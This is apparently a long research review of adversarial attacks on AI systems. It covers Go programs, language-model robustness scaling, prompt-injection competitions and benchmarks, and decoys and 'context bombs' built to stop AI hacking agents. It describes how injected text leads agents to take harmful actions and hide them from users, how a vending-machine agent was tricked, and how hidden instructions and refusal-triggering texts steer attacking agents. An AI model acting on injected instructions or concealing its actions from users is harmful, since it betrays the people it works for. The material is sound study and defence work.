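In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, changed its training so that 0.08% of its self-play games started from positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. After enough of this training, KataGo stopped losing to the original attacker. Tseng and colleagues then retrained the attacker against the defended program, and the attacker's win rate rose from 0% to 92% with only a slight change of strategy.

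Two new attackers beat the December 2023 version of KataGo. One used a different type of ring. The other used a "gift" attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason and a rule against repeating earlier positions stops it from recapturing. In February 2024 Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. By May, the new ring attack's win rate had dropped from 65% to 3%, and the gift attack's from 91% to zero. The researchers then retrained an older attacker, using less than 1% of the computing power that had gone into KataGo. It learned to use a bigger, longer ring and won 75% of its games.

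For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of attack and defence themselves. In each round they trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo could beat all the attackers it had trained against, at least when it searched a little. But it still lost to the ninth attacker, and to a new one that had never seen the intermediate versions. The new attacker was trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defended KataGo, and it won 81% of games at 512 visits. The defence also weakened KataGo's normal play. At 4,096 visits, the original KataGo won 66% of games against the defended version.

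The attackers' rings of stones looked like minor variations to a person, and anyone who could beat one could almost certainly beat them all. KataGo seems to have learned each variation separately. The wallabies that learned to fear a fox generalized at least a little, since they also became wary of cats.

The third defence tested an explanation that Wu had suggested. KataGo's convolutional network builds up its view of the board from small patches, so it may have learned a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and such a rule could fail on a large ring. Tseng and colleagues trained a program with a vision transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board directly. It played at about the level of the best humans and won two of three games against professionals. The original attacker, with no further training, beat it in 2.5% of games at 512 visits. A retrained attacker won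 78% of games at 65,536 visits.

The table shows the attackers' win rates at three levels of search. The last column compares the computing power used to train each attacker, including any earlier attacker it was built from, with that used to train the defended program.

| Defence | Attack | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits | Attacker's training cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
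| Known positions, December 2023 | Gift | 91% | – | – | 6% |
| Known positions, December 2023 | Ring | – | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| Known positions, May 2024 | Bigger ring | – | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | Ninth attacker | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | New attacker | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | – | – | 78% | 467% |

Retraining the attacker against the vision transformer took about three-quarters as much computing power as training the program itself. The figure is so high because the program took little computing power to train.

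Because the type of network can't be the sole cause, Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. A program that plays only itself may never face an opponent that punishes its bad habits, much as island prey never met a cat. They also found that the vision transformer became *more* vulnerable to the original attacker as it got stronger during training, as did a convolutional program trained for comparison. This is evidence against the idea that skill brings safety, but the attacker had learned to beat a very strong program, so it may have been better suited to strong opponents than weak ones.

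A commenter in the discussion about superhuman Go had suggested that KataGo might have either one or two bugs that more training could fix, or so many errors that a new attacker could always find another. The later results fall in between. Most of the reliable attacks use rings, so there may be only a few basic weaknesses, but the ring weakness comes in so many versions that nobody had managed to remove it through training.

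### Why deeper search helps only partly

Search gives a program some protection because it can show that a move loses before the program plays it. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo had made the losing mistake with 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them.

But a ring attack can make the capture unavoidable more moves in advance. Wang and colleagues compared an attacker trained against shallow search with one trained against deep search. On average, KataGo's last chance to prevent the capture came 6.4 moves before it with the first attacker and 8.4 moves before it with the second. If KataGo had to consider three options at each move, looking two moves further would take about nine times as much search. The researchers also examined five positions from games that KataGo had lost at 1 million visits. With 1 billion visits, it still chose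 a losing move in all five.

In the gift attack, the loss always follows within a few moves, so deeper search can find it, and the attack's win rate drops sharply once KataGo uses more than about 1,000 visits. A commenter on *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' summary of their later work, suggested that the gift attack and the new attack on the nine-round defence both push the collapse just beyond what the network can predict. That would explain why both work much less well against deep search. The explanation fits less well with the ninth attacker, which still won 42% of its games at 65,536 visits.

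So extra thinking time makes attacks harder and stops some of them, but it isn't a reliable defence when the program's basic judgement is wrong. Separate experiments test whether the same holds for language models that reason before they answer.

### What it took to find the trick

The attacker had a copy of its target and about 1 million games to practise on, advantages that people facing a hostile AI system might lack. Someone who played one game an hour, day and night, would need about 115 years to play that many.

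KataGo also couldn't learn from one game to the next, whereas a person who had lost a few rings of stones would start to watch for them. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update a program while someone is attacking it, but they didn't test any. In their experiments, only developers could respond, and a specific attack nearly stopped working once they did.

Fixing a known attack also took relatively little compute. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much compute as training the defences. Defenders still have to find an attack before they can train against it, and an attacker needs to find only one that they missed.

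Defences also made the tricks harder for a person to use. Pelrine couldn't make the gift attack work at 256 or 512 visits. Copying the ring attack against the December 2023 version took more than 20 attempts at 512 visits, although the bigger ring beat the same version on the third attempt at 4,096 visits.

It is less clear how far the results extend beyond Go. Tseng and colleagues argue that Go should be an easy place to build a reliable system, because players have few legal moves and the training already consists of contests. If defences fail there, they may do worse in messier settings. But Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. They point to other training methods that might do better, including one used for a program that beat professional poker players.

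The Go experiments also don't show whether generality would help a system resist tricks. KataGo can't investigate why a weak opponent keeps building the same odd shape, look up the attack or refuse to play. A more general system might have ways of noticing the trick that KataGo lacks. The experiments are still strong evidence that being very good at a task doesn't make a system hard to trick at that task.

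### Work since May 2024

KataGo began releasing stronger versions with a larger network in May 2024. Tseng and colleagues didn't attack these newer versions, and there seems to be no published test of whether the ring attacks still work on them. The version they beat is still in use. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) uses it to judge which side is winning in 200,000 positions from games between strong players. This use is reasonable if few of those positions contain the kind of ring KataGo misjudges.

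Combining convolutional and transformer layers may help. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, alternated the two in one network. On 24 games from the original attacker, the attack's success rate was 24% against this network, compared with 70% against a purely convolutional network trained in the same way. The mixed network was also the stronger player. But KataGo's own defences had already stopped the original attack completely, and retrained attackers then beat those defences.

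Searches for weaknesses have also worked outside board games. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) applies a method called MADRID to TiZero, a leading program for a football video game. MADRID starts from random arrangements of the players and the ball, alters them slightly and keeps those in which TiZero does worst compared with other programs. It does this for each of 160 areas of the pitch, producing a map of weaknesses, including some that involve the offside rule. But MADRID can place the players anywhere, whereas a real opponent would have to bring about the same situation through play.

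## Tests of whether more capable language models are harder to trick

KataGo can only play Go, so its failures are limited evidence about general systems. Large language models are a better test because they can write programs, answer email and use a web browser. Developers also release them in many sizes, so researchers can try the same attack on a weak model and a strong one.

A new model is usually more capable than the last one, but its developers have usually also given it more training to resist attacks. If it is harder to trick, either change could be the reason.

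### Size without special training

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, separated the two by attacking models of different sizes before and after adversarial training. They used ten models from the Pythia family, the largest about 1,500 times the size of the smallest, and several from Qwen2.5, a newer and stronger family. They turned most of these into classifiers that answer a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether an email is spam, whether a film review is positive or whether two passwords match. Even the smallest model could do most of these tasks well. The researchers also counted only texts that a model had judged correctly before the attack, so they didn't mistake lack of ability for lack of robustness.

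Each attack added a short string of text to the end of the input. The crudest repeatedly tried strings of ten random tokens (words or pieces of words). GCG, a much stronger attack, used the model's internal parameters to calculate which tokens to swap. BEAST built its string token by token without needing the parameters.

Size alone gave no consistent protection. On film reviews, the GCG attack fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Size made no difference when the task was to compare the lengths of two words. Larger Qwen2.5 models were harder to fool on film reviews but not on spam.

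The exception was a test in which Qwen2.5 models had to refuse harmful requests. Each model was harder to trick than the next smaller one. These models had already been through safety training, and Howe and colleagues think the larger ones had learned more from it.

Some tricks may work better on larger models. Howe and colleagues cite a study by Cem Anil and colleagues (2024) of attacks that fill a long prompt with examples of bad behaviour for the model to copy. These attacks often work better on larger models that can read longer prompts. A model that learns quickly from examples may also learn quickly from an attacker's, much as gannets learned to follow fishing boats.

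### What larger models learn from being attacked

In each round of adversarial training, the researchers attacked the current model, added 200 of the altered texts to a pool and trained the model on a mixture of altered and ordinary texts. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought the rate below 5% for models of every size.

Larger models needed fewer rounds to become equally robust, so they learned more from each example. But each round took more computing power, and they used more in total. The larger models that started with an advantage kept it but did not increase it.

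Training against GCG also protected models of every size against BEAST, a weaker attack. The researchers then moved GCG's string from the end of the text to a point 90% of the way through. Larger models kept most of their resistance, while smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When the string came at the beginning, training gave no model reliable protection. This failure after only a change of position is a reason not to stretch the multi-predator hypothesis into a claim that practice against some attacks protects against all.

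Training on easy attacks made of random strings also helped larger models little. It made small models somewhat better at resisting GCG, whose success rate against them fell from above 95% to below 75%.

Howe and colleagues also asked who gains more when both sides spend more. For the spam task, they worked out how much computing power an attacker needed to keep a 2% success rate as the defender did more training. On their graph, the relation is roughly

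attacker's compute = *c* × (defender's compute)^*s*

*s* was below 1 for every model size. If *s* were 0.5, a defender who doubled their training compute would multiply the compute needed for the attack by only 2^0.5 ≈ 1.4, so an attacker who also doubled their compute would gain an advantage.

But the attacker's advantage shrank as models got larger. If that trend continued, attacking a large enough model would eventually take more resources than defending it. That is a long extrapolation, because the largest model in this comparison had about 12 billion parameters and could only sort emails.

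### Public competitions

Attackers can gain much more by tricking an agent, a model that can use tools and act for its user. An agent may read an email from a stranger and then move money or delete files. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people tried to exploit agents with prompt injections.

There were 41 scenarios. In one, a user asks an agent to check for urgent emails, and a marketing message tricks the agent into marking a contract deadline as read and leaving it out of the summary. In most scenarios, the agent had to carry out the harmful action and give the user a final answer that showed no sign of it.

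Of about 272,000 attempts, 8,648 (roughly 3%) succeeded, including some against each of the 13 models. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest success rate at 0.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest at 8.5%. More capable models were only slightly more robust on the whole, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was both very capable and very vulnerable. In 2025, Andy Zou and colleagues also reported only a limited correlation between capability and robustness in an earlier competition with 22 agents and 1.8 million attempts.

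Capability could still make models harder to trick despite the weak correlation across 13 models, because the models came from different companies, which may have put very different amounts of work into security. But the results show that a buyer can't assume the most capable model is the hardest to trick.

The number of successful attacks rose steadily throughout the competition, so the participants weren't running out of ideas. Some general strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several families of models. But Dziemian and colleagues also released 95 attacks that had beaten a Qwen model and didn't work on any closed model.

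Participants could read the conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action they needed to cause, which is more help than most criminals have. But they couldn't continue the conversation after the agent responded, so the competition didn't test attacks that develop over several exchanges.

### A model trained to attack other models

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (July 2026) described a model that automates this work. Like KataGo, GPT-Red learned by playing. It attacked a varied group of defending models, which were learning at the same time, and earned a reward whenever it caused a valid failure. The defenders earned rewards for resisting the attack and finishing their original task. Finishing the task matters because a model can become very hard to trick by refusing to do anything.

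GPT-Red could beat nearly every model it faced, up to and including GPT-5.5. It found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios copied from the competition, compared with 13% for people. OpenAI doesn't report how many attempts either side made, and a machine can make far more than people can.

GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that was running a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, to order an item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents too, and to cancel another customer's order.

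OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's *direct* prompt injections, which usually means text an attacker types to a model rather than hides in something it reads. An early version of GPT-Red had found a type of attack that worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports that the training didn't reduce the model's normal abilities.

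These are large improvements, but the 0.05% comes from tests against the attacker whose methods GPT-5.6 had trained on. KataGo also stopped losing to its original attacker, then lost to a retrained one. GPT-5.6's results in an outside test were less impressive.

### System cards and stronger attackers

The outside test comes from Gray Swan, the security company that ran the 2026 competition. It collected attacks that had worked on several models and tried them on new ones. Anthropic published results in July 2026 in its system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's abilities and risks:

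| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did barely better than GPT-5.5, despite being trained against GPT-Red. OpenAI had also trained GPT-5.5 against earlier attackers, so this doesn't compare a model that had such training with one that didn't. It still shows that a large gain against one attacker can leave the risk from another almost unchanged.

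Sol, the most capable of the three versions of GPT-5.6, was also the hardest to trick, which fits the idea that capability helps. The results for Anthropic's models are mixed. In the table, Mythos 5 was harder to trick than Sonnet 5, a less capable model. But when both used a web browser without added safeguards, attacks succeeded 29.7% of the time against Mythos 5 and 0.93% against Sonnet 5.

In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gave results on an enlarged version of Gray Swan's test. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 4.8% of the time against Opus 5. The best result from another company was 9.2%, for Gemini 3.7 Flash, and most other models were between 24% and 53%. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that it matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test. However,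 it refused malicious requests from users less often than the other models tested, so a model that is better at resisting injected instructions is not necessarily better at refusing malicious users.

The September card also shows that a model's good score can worsen sharply when only the attacker improves. Gray Swan has an automated attacker called Shade, which makes 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. An older version succeeded in 2.68% of its attempts against Opus 5. Gray Swan then trained a new version for longer and on more varied attacks. Against the same model, it succeeded in 90.93% of its attempts and at least once in every scenario. Anthropic considers the test easier for attackers than real life because the attacker had trained on the same 40 scenarios.

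The new attacker succeeded in 56.87% of its attempts against Fable 5.1, but every successful attack came through Opus 4.8, an older model. A filter that looks for requests related to hacking was passing about 64% of the requests to Opus 4.8. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a failure, but the filter may have diverted the most dangerous attacks, so Fable 5.1 might not have resisted them all. An attacker can still succeed without fooling the newest model if the system passes requests to an older one.

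Safeguards around a model can make more difference than the choice of model. In an earlier browser test by Anthropic, an automated attacker succeeded 8.0% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 12.0% of the time against the smaller Haiku 4.5. Improved safeguards lowered the rates to 1.4% and 2.4%, so Haiku with them was tricked less often than Opus without them.

Safeguards add less protection when they miss the same attacks that fool the model. Anthropic has filters that scan whatever the model reads for injected instructions. Against the new version of Shade, they cut the attack success rate from 90.93% to 18.21% on Opus 5, but only from 19.47% to 15.76% on Sonnet 5. The attacks that fooled Sonnet 5 apparently tended to get past the filters as well.

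### Whether thinking longer helps

Many recent models can write out their reasoning before they act, which could give them time to notice that an instruction came from a stranger's email and not from their user. According to Howe and colleagues, work by Wojciech Zaremba and colleagues (2025) suggests that giving models more computing power when they answer can reliably make them more robust.

Anthropic's figures are less consistent. The table gives the share of Shade's attempts that succeeded without added filters. For the Claude 5 models, it uses Anthropic's September figures, because Gray Swan had found that thinking was on during earlier runs labelled "without thinking".

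| Model | Test | Without thinking | With thinking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.8 | Coding, older attacker | 17.44% | 7.03% |
| Opus 4.8 | Operating a computer | 6.21% | 7.14% |
| Opus 5 | Coding, older attacker | 3.61% | 2.68% |
| Opus 5 | Coding, new attacker | 84.94% | 90.93% |
| Opus 5 | Operating a computer | 3.57% | 0.18% |
| Sonnet 5 | Coding, older attacker | 0.15% | 0.30% |
| Sonnet 5 | Coding, new attacker | 40.30% | 19.47% |
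| Sonnet 5 | Operating a computer | 4.86% | 2.25% |

Thinking helped in five of the eight comparisons, sometimes a great deal, and the model did slightly worse with it in the other three. When Opus 5 operated a computer, thinking cut the number of successful attacks from about 100 to 5 out of 2,800. Against the strongest attacker, thinking didn't help Opus 5, just as extra search often failed to protect KataGo from the ring attack.

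Reasoning also gives attackers something new to imitate. OpenAI calls the type of attack that worked so well on GPT-5.1 "Fake Chain-of-Thought", after the usual name for a model's written reasoning. In the 2026 competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the worst result even though it was one of only three models with thinking switched on. It differs from the others in too many ways to conclude that thinking caused the result, but thinking wasn't enough to protect it.

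### One model, many success rates

The measured success rate of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 varies between tests. It was 0.5% in the public competition and 8.0% in Anthropic's browser test. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a rate of 4.7% for a single attempt on a benchmark of "very strong" attacks. For Opus 5, the rate per attempt ranges from 0.2% on the July version of Gray Swan's benchmark to 90.93% against the new version of Shade.

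These figures could all be correct, because each test had a different attacker. The competition was open to beginners, and its results include their failed attempts. Benchmarks contain only attacks that have already worked on something, while Shade can refine its attacks through training. The tests also define success differently. The competition usually required the agent to hide what it had done, which makes an attack harder.

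Results can differ between versions of the same benchmark. Gray Swan's July version had 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, and the September version had 1,804 attacks in 37. This change and the use of fallback models may explain why the rate at which attacks succeeded against Opus 5 within 15 attempts rose from 2.0% to 4.8%. Anthropic also points out that models do worse on attacks from competitions in which people targeted them directly, so a model that nobody targeted may look safer than it is.

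So the failure rates of 0.05% for GPT-5.6 Sol against GPT-Red and 0.2% for Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark don't show which model is safer. On the one test that included both, Sol failed about 3.1% of the time on a single attempt, roughly 15 times as often as Opus 5. Comparisons over time are useful only if the attacker stays the same, and even then a better attacker might succeed more often.

### Many tries or only one

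A low success rate per attempt is much less reassuring when an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt is independent and works with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each attempt has a 2% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 35 attempts works is 1 − 0.98³⁵ ≈ 51%. Reaching the same chance takes about 350 attempts at 0.2% and nearly 1,400 at 0.05%. A program can easily make that many attempts if nobody blocks it. Someone who needs a single input to work the first time has only a 2% or 0.2% chance.

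Real attempts aren't independent. For Claude Opus 4.5, The Decoder reports success rates of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after a hundred. Independent attempts would have given 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred. Attacks seem to succeed quickly on some targets and almost never on others. When Opus 5 was operating a computer, all five successful attacks were in one of 14 scenarios. If the risk had been spread evenly, the five successes would probably have been spread across about four scenarios. In any of the other 13, an attacker would have failed even with 200 attempts.

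Attempts can also build on each other. VentureBeat reports that in a test by the security company Promptfoo, attempts to make GPT-5.2 break its rules succeeded 4.3% of the time at first, but 78.5% of the time when the attacker could continue the conversation.

For a weaker party trying to control a dangerous system, these rates mix up two of the four conditions. They mostly measure how hard it is to find a working trick, not how reliably the best one works once found, because they average over many different attacks, including the bad ones. If 98 of 100 inputs never work and two always do, the success rate is 2%, but someone who could test all 100 on an exact copy of the target would be certain to succeed on the first real attempt.

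For example, GPT-Red's failed attacks on the vending machine happened in the simulation, and the attack it finally used on the real agent achieved all three goals. Defenders who plant prompt injections to disrupt AI hackers could practise in the same way if they had the hacker's model. Otherwise, they would have to rely on a trick developed on another model, which might not work on the hacker's, just as 95 attacks that beat Qwen beat no closed model.

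Testing a trick on one model also doesn't ensure that it will work on later ones. The attack that worked 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 worked less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, so a defender who had saved it for an emergency would probably have failed.

### Whether anyone can fix prompt injection completely

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre believes prompt injection may never be fully fixed. OpenAI said much the same in December 2025, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The article's title refers to a test where no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in any of 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic had switched on its strongest safeguards, which check both what the model reads and what it is about to do.

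Anthropic repeated the test in September with 110 scenarios, and again no attack succeeded against Opus 5 or Fable 5.1. With ten attempts per scenario, each model faced 1,100 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. Red teamers had also developed the attacks on an older model rather than on these two. Given the new version of Shade's results against Opus 5, it would be unwise to call the problem solved before an equally strong attacker has trained against the full set of safeguards.

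In *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier says that preventing prompt injection is impossible in the general case but that developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases. These claims are compatible because a working trick may always exist, even as finding one becomes too slow or expensive for most attackers.

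One of his readers disputed the word "impossible". Current language models receive the user's instructions and a stranger's email as one continuous stream of text, and the reader agreed that such models may always confuse the two to some degree. But other designs seem possible, such as one that keeps trusted and untrusted text apart. If the reader is right, prompt injection persists because of how developers build these models, and making the same kind of model more capable may reduce the problem but never remove it.

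## Trials of traps set for AI hacking agents

Prompt injection can harm people who rely on an AI agent, but it might also help people defend themselves against one. An agent that breaks into computers has to read what they send back, and the defender can write some of that text. Since 2024, researchers have been testing whether such text can steer or stop the agent. Their trials come closest to a direct test of whether such tricks work on capable AI systems.

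Most of the trials use decoys. A *honeypot* is a fake machine or service. A *canary* is a smaller decoy, such as a fake password, that raises an alarm when someone reads or uses it. Legitimate users have no reason to access either, so any access suggests an intruder.

Decoys can hinder human attackers even when they suspect a trap. *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) cites a study of 130 professional security testers. Those who had heard there might be decoys worked harder and made less progress, even when they couldn't reliably tell which systems were fake.

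### The first trials

*Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) describes Mantis, a system that sets up a fake service beside a real one and makes it look easy to break into. One decoy is a file server that lets anyone log in, and another is a login page with a well-known flaw. Once an agent breaks into the decoy, Mantis hides an instruction in the reply. A person looking at the screen wouldn't see it, but the agent reads the raw text.

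Mantis can use the instruction to get the agent to open its own computer to the defender. It can also send the agent into a "tarpit", a fake file system with endless folders. The researchers saw no agent turn back once inside, even when a folder listed thousands of other folders. They quote Tinbergen and call their decoys supernormal stimuli because the decoys exaggerate the signs of an easy target.

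The trials of Mantis, a defence that sets traps for AI hacking agents, used three agents running on GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three practice machines rated "very easy". Easy machines are harder to defend because an agent needs only a few steps to find the real flaw. Without Mantis, the agents captured the target file in 134 of 150 runs. With Mantis, they captured it in 11 of 450, and the defence had its intended effect about 95% of the time.

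Some agents escaped because they bungled their attack on the fake login page, so they never received the instruction and moved on to the real service. A trap that is triggered only by a successful break-in may therefore work better on more skilled agents.

In a Cambridge thesis, *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats*, Heckel (2024) put the text where an agent would see it earlier. Hacking agents usually begin by scanning a network, and the scan can show a short greeting from each machine. Heckel put different texts in a decoy's greeting and tested each one three times on agents running on Llama 3 405B, Mistral Large 2 and GPT-4o, then repeated the tests after warning the agents that the scan might contain a prompt injection.

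| Text in the greeting | Successes without a warning | Successes with a warning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An appeal to stop because the attack is wrong | 1 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| A command to run | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| A pointer to a fake hacking tool | 6.5 of 9 | 5 of 9 |

The 6.5 includes half a mark for Llama, which tended to inspect the fake tool until it ran out of steps. In every trial after the warning, GPT-4o ignored the command but still ran the fake tool. These samples are tiny, but the moral appeals clearly did badly. Agents also ignored texts that imitated the format of their own reasoning, even after Heckel used software to improve the wording.

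Heckel concluded that defenders should exploit an agent's readiness to attack rather than try to trigger its safeguards, because an attacker using a downloaded model may have removed them.

Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2025), in *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, relied less on prompt injection, which most of their 15 techniques don't use. Cloaks hide valuable data behind misleading information, honey-tokens reveal that an intruder is an AI agent, and traps stall, confuse or crash it. Together, the techniques protected all 11 practice machines in the trial.

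One trap uses rare sequences of tokens that make a model produce gibberish. These may be the purest out-of-distribution inputs in any of the trials. They seemed likely to stop working soon, because Ayzenshteyn and colleagues planned to withhold the code for a month after publication so that developers could fix their models first.

### Fixed traps against newer agents

In *AgentSnare*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested how well such traps work on newer models. They planted 13 fixed traps based on Mantis and *Cloak, Honey, Trap* in 15 web applications with known flaws. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, MiniMax M3 and GLM-5.3 had three chances to break into each application. The agents succeeded in 29 of the 60 pairings of model and application without traps, and in the same number with all 13 traps in place.

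The agents ignored six of the traps because these were unrelated to what they were trying at the time. They gave up on another five after one or two checks. The last two failed because the agents already had a working way in.

This test differed from the earlier trials in the timing of the traps, the applications and the agent software. Mantis waits until an agent has broken into a decoy, when the agent is easier to influence, whereas the 13 traps were in place from the start. Still, a defender who had relied on the near-perfect results of 2024 and 2025 would have gained no protection in this test.

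### Tracebit's context bombs

In July 2026 Tracebit, a company that sells canaries, reported much better results with a different kind of text. Its *Context Bombs* (2026) describes short texts on forbidden subjects that make an AI model refuse to continue. Tracebit hid them in a decoy "secret", the kind of record companies use to store passwords.

In *Context bombs*, Tracebit's own announcement, Cox (2026) explains that alarms alone left defenders too little time. In an earlier test, the best models took a critical action within 14 minutes on average, and canaries gave defenders a head start of only about eight minutes.

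For the new trial, Tracebit built a cloud account with roughly 300 resources and ten possible attack paths. It gave each agent a login with few privileges and told the agent to explore fully, do as much as it could without destroying anything, and stay hidden where possible. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and three Chinese models: Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek 4 Pro and GLM 5.2. Tracebit scored 152 runs, some in a clean account and the others in an identical account with one added decoy.

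| Average over the five models | Clean account | With a context bomb |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completed at least one attack path | 91% | 15% |
| Gained full admin access | 57% | 5% |
| Gained admin access and a lasting foothold | 36% | 1% |
| Attack paths completed per run | 1.53 | 0.16 |

Claude Opus 4.8 gained full admin access in 93% of clean runs and in none with a context bomb. Help Net Security's *"Context bombs" can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* reports that Gemini gained admin access and a lasting foothold in 60% of clean runs and in none with a context bomb. Kimi was the least affected, but the share of its runs that completed any attack path fell from 80% to 22%.

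The subject that worked best depended on the model. Texts about dangerous biology stopped Claude and Gemini. Texts in Chinese about politically sensitive topics often stopped the Chinese models when Chinese companies ran them. Tracebit mostly avoided texts about hacking, because an agent that had come that far was obviously willing to hack.

A text that makes a model refuse in a fresh conversation usually fails partway through an attack, after the model has read tens of thousands of tokens. Tracebit therefore tried many candidates on agents doing routine work in a small simulated account, discarded most of them and tested the rest in the full trial. Adding urgent wording or other common injection methods often helped.

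The trial has important limits. Tracebit sells the decoys and has added context bombs to its product, so it benefits from good results. It hasn't tested models whose safeguards have been removed, and the trial didn't include any OpenAI models, Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos.

The clean account had neither the text nor the decoy, so the trial doesn't strictly separate their effects. The text is the more likely cause, since agents in the earlier test carried on after setting off ordinary canaries.

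The samples are also small, with the 152 runs averaging about 15 for each model in each kind of account. If Opus 4.8 failed all 15 runs, its true success rate could still be as high as about 18%.

### A trained response in the wrong place

Context bombs work because developers trained models to refuse certain subjects, or because the companies running the models block those subjects. In ordinary use, text about dangerous biology often means that someone wants help with it, so refusing makes sense. In Tracebit's account, nobody was asking for that help. Evolutionary traps work the same way, through a familiar cue that no longer means what it usually does.

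Signal detection theory may explain why the refusal is so easy to trigger. Helping someone make a biological weapon would do far more harm than abandoning a harmless task, so developers have good reason to accept many false alarms.

For the same reason, developers can't simply remove the refusal, much as a warbler can't safely ignore the sound of a hungry brood. But they could train a model to consider who is asking for what, so that it doesn't stop merely because a forbidden subject appears in a file. They have a reason to do so, because according to Tracebit, criminals had already put similar texts in malicious software to make AI security tools refuse to examine it. The same training could also make hacking agents harder to stop.

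Attackers have more freedom than developers because they don't need the model to keep refusing. Heckel notes that people can easily remove the safety training from a downloaded model. An attacker might also filter out suspicious text before the agent reads it, or run a Chinese model on their own computers to avoid a provider's blocks. Context bombs should therefore work best against attackers who rent a well-guarded model and take few precautions.

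Tracebit says the strongest agents were affected most, but this isn't good evidence that greater ability makes a system easier to stop. Opus 4.8 performed better than Kimi without the decoy, so its performance could drop further. Stronger agents may also explore more of an account and so be more likely to read the decoy, and their developers may have trained them more thoroughly to refuse. The decoy works only if someone has already built that response into the agent, as Hinton wants to do with maternal care.

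### Agents that recognise decoys

For *Rouxii*, Cordeiro and colleagues tested two versions of an agent they built to attack networks containing honeypots. Both versions used the same models and tools, but only one version's prompt explained which clues give away well-known honeypots. Across three models and 11 network setups, the agent correctly identified 19% of the honeypots without the explanation and 97% with it. With the explanation, it mistook the real service for a honeypot only 0.7% of the time.

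The clues appeared about equally often for both versions, so the first version usually had the evidence but didn't recognize what it meant. Prey fail in the same way when they smell a new predator but don't treat the smell as a threat. Prey may need many generations to correct this, but the attacker only had to change the agent's prompt.

The honeypots were open-source programs whose weaknesses researchers had already described, so the 97% may not apply to new designs. But many honeypots in use are old. The study cites a survey of 7,605 honeypots on the internet, 27% of which had not been updated for 31 months.

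Suspicion could still help the defender by making agents too cautious. Cox reports that in Tracebit's earlier test, agents warned about possible deception were much less likely to do the worst damage. But a defender can't choose the attacker's prompt, and the low false-alarm rate in *Rouxii* suggests that an agent with good clues can avoid honeypots without avoiding many real targets.

### Decoys that adapt

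Wang, Zhao and colleagues responded to the failure of fixed traps with AgentSnare, a decoy that grows as the agent explores it. When an agent requests a file that doesn't exist yet, a small language model generates one that fits what the agent seems to be looking for. A separate program records everything generated so far, so that later responses are consistent with earlier ones.

The researchers trained the small model on simulated attacks. At each step, they generated several replies, simulated what an attacker would do after each one and kept the reply most likely to keep the attacker engaged. Ponce's team had used a similar process of trial and selection to find pictures that excited monkeys' neurons. None of the four attacking models in the main test had been used as the simulated attacker, so the trick also worked on models the defender hadn't been trained against.

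| Defence | Successful pairings of model and application |
| --- | --- |
| None | 29 of 60 |
| 13 fixed traps | 29 of 60 |
| Cowrie, a scripted honeypot | 19 of 60 |
| HoneyLLMd, an adaptive honeypot | 13 of 60 |
| AgentSnare | 0 of 60 |

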